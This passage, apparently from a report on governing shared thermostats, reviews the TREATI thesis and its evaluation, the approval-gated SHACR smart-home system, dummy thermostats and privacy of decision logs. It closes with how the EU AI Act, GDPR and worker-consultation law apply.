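*Rationale Management for Event-Based Arbitration of Thermal Quality in Shared Spaces*, a doctoral thesis by the same researcher, von Frankenberg und Ludwigsdorff (2022), gives the fuller version. In it, TREATI scores each option, with 60% of the weight on predicted satisfaction, 20% on energy, and the rest on fairness and the effort required of occupants. If the software saves these scores, an auditor can see why it rejected a warmer setting, but still has to ask who chose the 60% weight for satisfaction.

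The thesis tested TREATI on 10,849 simulated disputes in an office with up to 12 invented occupants. Predicted satisfaction averaged 89%, compared with 69% for a controller based on the PMV and 66% for leaving the temperature alone. But TREATI was likely to win this comparison because it could choose either of those two methods itself, and it chose mainly by predicted satisfaction, the measure used to compare them. It also scored much better on fairness, but von Frankenberg und Ludwigsdorff generated the past decisions behind that score at random and cautions against reading much into it.

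In the results, TREATI did slightly worse on energy than the PMV controller, although the abstract says it had lower energy demand than both alternatives. The conclusion acknowledges that the expected savings did not appear.

The simulation also shows why a record must include the number of people present. When fewer than a quarter of the occupants voted, predicted satisfaction was still 87%, because TREATI counted only voters. By the thesis's measure of uncertainty, an average of 78% of the occupants could have been dissatisfied if everyone was present.

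In about a third of the disputes, TREATI left the thermostat alone and suggested that people change their clothes, use a fan or heater, or have a drink. Real people might refuse these suggestions. The pandemic prevented a trial with real occupants, so the thesis provides no evidence that they would understand or trust the recorded reasons.

### Approval before a rule changes

A record of reasons helps after a decision, but an operator can also prevent some problems by requiring approval before anyone changes the rules. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) describes a smart-home system that requires such approval. Residents often write separate rules that interfere with one another. For example, a heater may warm a room until another rule opens a motorised window, which cools the room and starts the heater again.

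SHACR uses a map of the home's devices, rooms and rules, along with physical effects such as a heater warming the air. A language model searches the map for conflicts, explains the chain of causes to the user and proposes a repair. Four of its five tools can only read the map. The fifth changes a rule, and the software runs it only after the user approves that particular change. The model may propose a new condition or a different priority for a rule, but it may not delete rules or invent devices.

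After each repair, SHACR checks whether the conflict is gone. As Marghalani and colleagues describe it, this check looks only for contradictory commands to the same device, so it could approve a repair that leaves the heater and the window working against each other.

Marghalani and colleagues tested how well SHACR found conflicts among 203 rules in 70 simulated flats. It found 70 of the 88 rules involved in conflicts and wrongly flagged 20 of the other 115. With seven worked examples in its instructions, it found 79 and flagged none wrongly. Some of those examples targeted mistakes it had made on the same flats, so it would probably do worse in a new building, as the researchers acknowledge. No residents took part in the test, so it didn't show how real users would respond to SHACR's proposals. If many are false alarms, users may start approving them without reading them.

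The main difficulty is deciding whose approval counts. If the owner is the user, the owner can approve a third ballot for itself without asking E. A better procedure would require approval from both the owner and someone the occupants had chosen, and would record both names and the date, giving an auditor direct evidence that a change was authorized. It would also slow down useful changes and let either side block them, so urgent safety changes would need an exception that expired after a few days.

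### Thermostats connected to nothing

Some office thermostats have no effect on the heating or cooling. The evidence is old and informal. In 2003 the trade magazine *Air Conditioning, Heating & Refrigeration News* asked its readers about dummy thermostats, and most of the roughly 70 people who answered said they had installed one. Readers chose whether to respond, so the poll suggests that the practice was real but doesn't show how common it was.

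One argument for dummy thermostats is that people often feel better when they believe they have some control. If turning the dial makes E more comfortable and leaves nobody worse off, a dummy thermostat may seem harmless.

But the dial does harm E, who believes the problem is being dealt with and so may not complain, ask for another desk or bring a heater. The operator also loses the information a complaint would have provided. And the scheme works only while E doesn't know about it, so E could not have agreed to it. An honest alternative is a button labelled "Tell us how you feel", with a note saying that staff review the answers each week. It might provide some of the same comfort, and E would know to look for other help in the meantime.

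Software can create a dummy thermostat without disconnecting any wires, by accepting E's request and giving it zero weight. Under a median rule, E's vote may also have no effect on a particular day, but it would if other people voted differently. The operator should explain this difference to the occupants, because the two cases look the same from E's desk.

### Privacy and control of the record

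A detailed record can harm the people it is meant to protect. It might show that E arrives at ten, leaves at four and always asks for the warmest room, and a manager could guess from this that E is ill. The record's list of applied limits would also include the private minimum temperature set for A's heart. People who fear this kind of exposure may stop voting. In a 2020 survey of 100 people by von Frankenberg, 46% had a disagreement about temperature at least once a month, and one respondent felt unable to mention discomfort because of their low position in the company.

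The operator could replace names with codes and give the key only to the auditor. That works in a large building, but on a floor with five people, colleagues will soon recognise whoever always asks for 25 °C. TREATI can replace an identified person with a persona, a general description of someone with similar preferences and needs. This protects people better, but an auditor can no longer check whether the system counted a particular person's votes. Deleting detailed entries after a few months reduces the risk too, but it hides slow changes. Receipts avoid much of this problem, because each person can check their own entries without seeing anyone else's.

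The owner usually holds the record and may have a reason to change it. To help occupants detect changes, the software can calculate a short code, called a hash, from each day's entries and send it to them that evening. If anyone later alters even one figure, the record will no longer produce the same code. This is cheap, and the code by itself does not reveal the votes. But the code cannot prove that the entries were true when the software saved them, and the owner can still refuse to hand them over. An independent firm could hold a copy instead, but someone would have to pay the firm, and health data could leak from one more place.

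### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, imposes transparency duties on some others and leaves the rest largely unregulated. Amendments that postponed the high-risk requirements took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

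| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Most rules | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed areas | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the listed areas include employment and critical infrastructure. The European Commission counts safety components in the supply of heating or electricity as high-risk because a failure could endanger lives. That seems to describe a district heating network rather than an office thermostat. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* also reads the category narrowly, based on the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). An ordinary comfort controller is therefore probably not high-risk, although AI used as a safety component in a gas boiler might be.

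The way an employer uses the system could change its risk category. The employment area covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers, so a comfort system that also scored people's punctuality from presence data would probably be high-risk. A sensor that detected E's pain might not be, because SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* places purely physical states such as pain and fatigue outside the high-risk area for biometrics.

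High-risk systems must keep automatic logs, normally for at least six months, and employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. People have a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them, but this right excludes critical infrastructure. If a utility's emergency system for locking thermostats counted as critical infrastructure, the people locked out could not use this right to demand a reason. A building's chatbot, whatever its risk category, must make clear that people are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious.

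Data protection law applies to any of these systems that uses personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), E can ask for a copy of E's own votes and presence data. Health data has extra protection, and the EU's highest court has interpreted the term to include data from which someone could infer an illness. An employer may collect only the data that a stated purpose requires, so it should define the audit before it starts keeping records. It can seldom rely on workers' consent, because they may not feel free to refuse. The 2026 amendments extended the legal basis for using data to detect certain kinds of bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This may make it easier to compare discomfort across groups.

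Workers also have some right to be consulted. A 1989 EU directive requires employers to consult them on how new technology will affect their health and safety, including through the working environment. In Germany, an employer would usually need the agreement of the elected works council before introducing technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance, such as an app that records who is in the office.

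These laws deal with danger, surveillance and serious decisions about individuals. None of them specifically requires an ordinary comfort controller to publish its voting rule, record the owner's ballots or prove that it counted every request. A tenant could demand all three in the lease, along with the right to appoint an auditor. The night cleaner has no lease, so they would have to rely on the tenant or the cleaning contractor to ask for the same protection.
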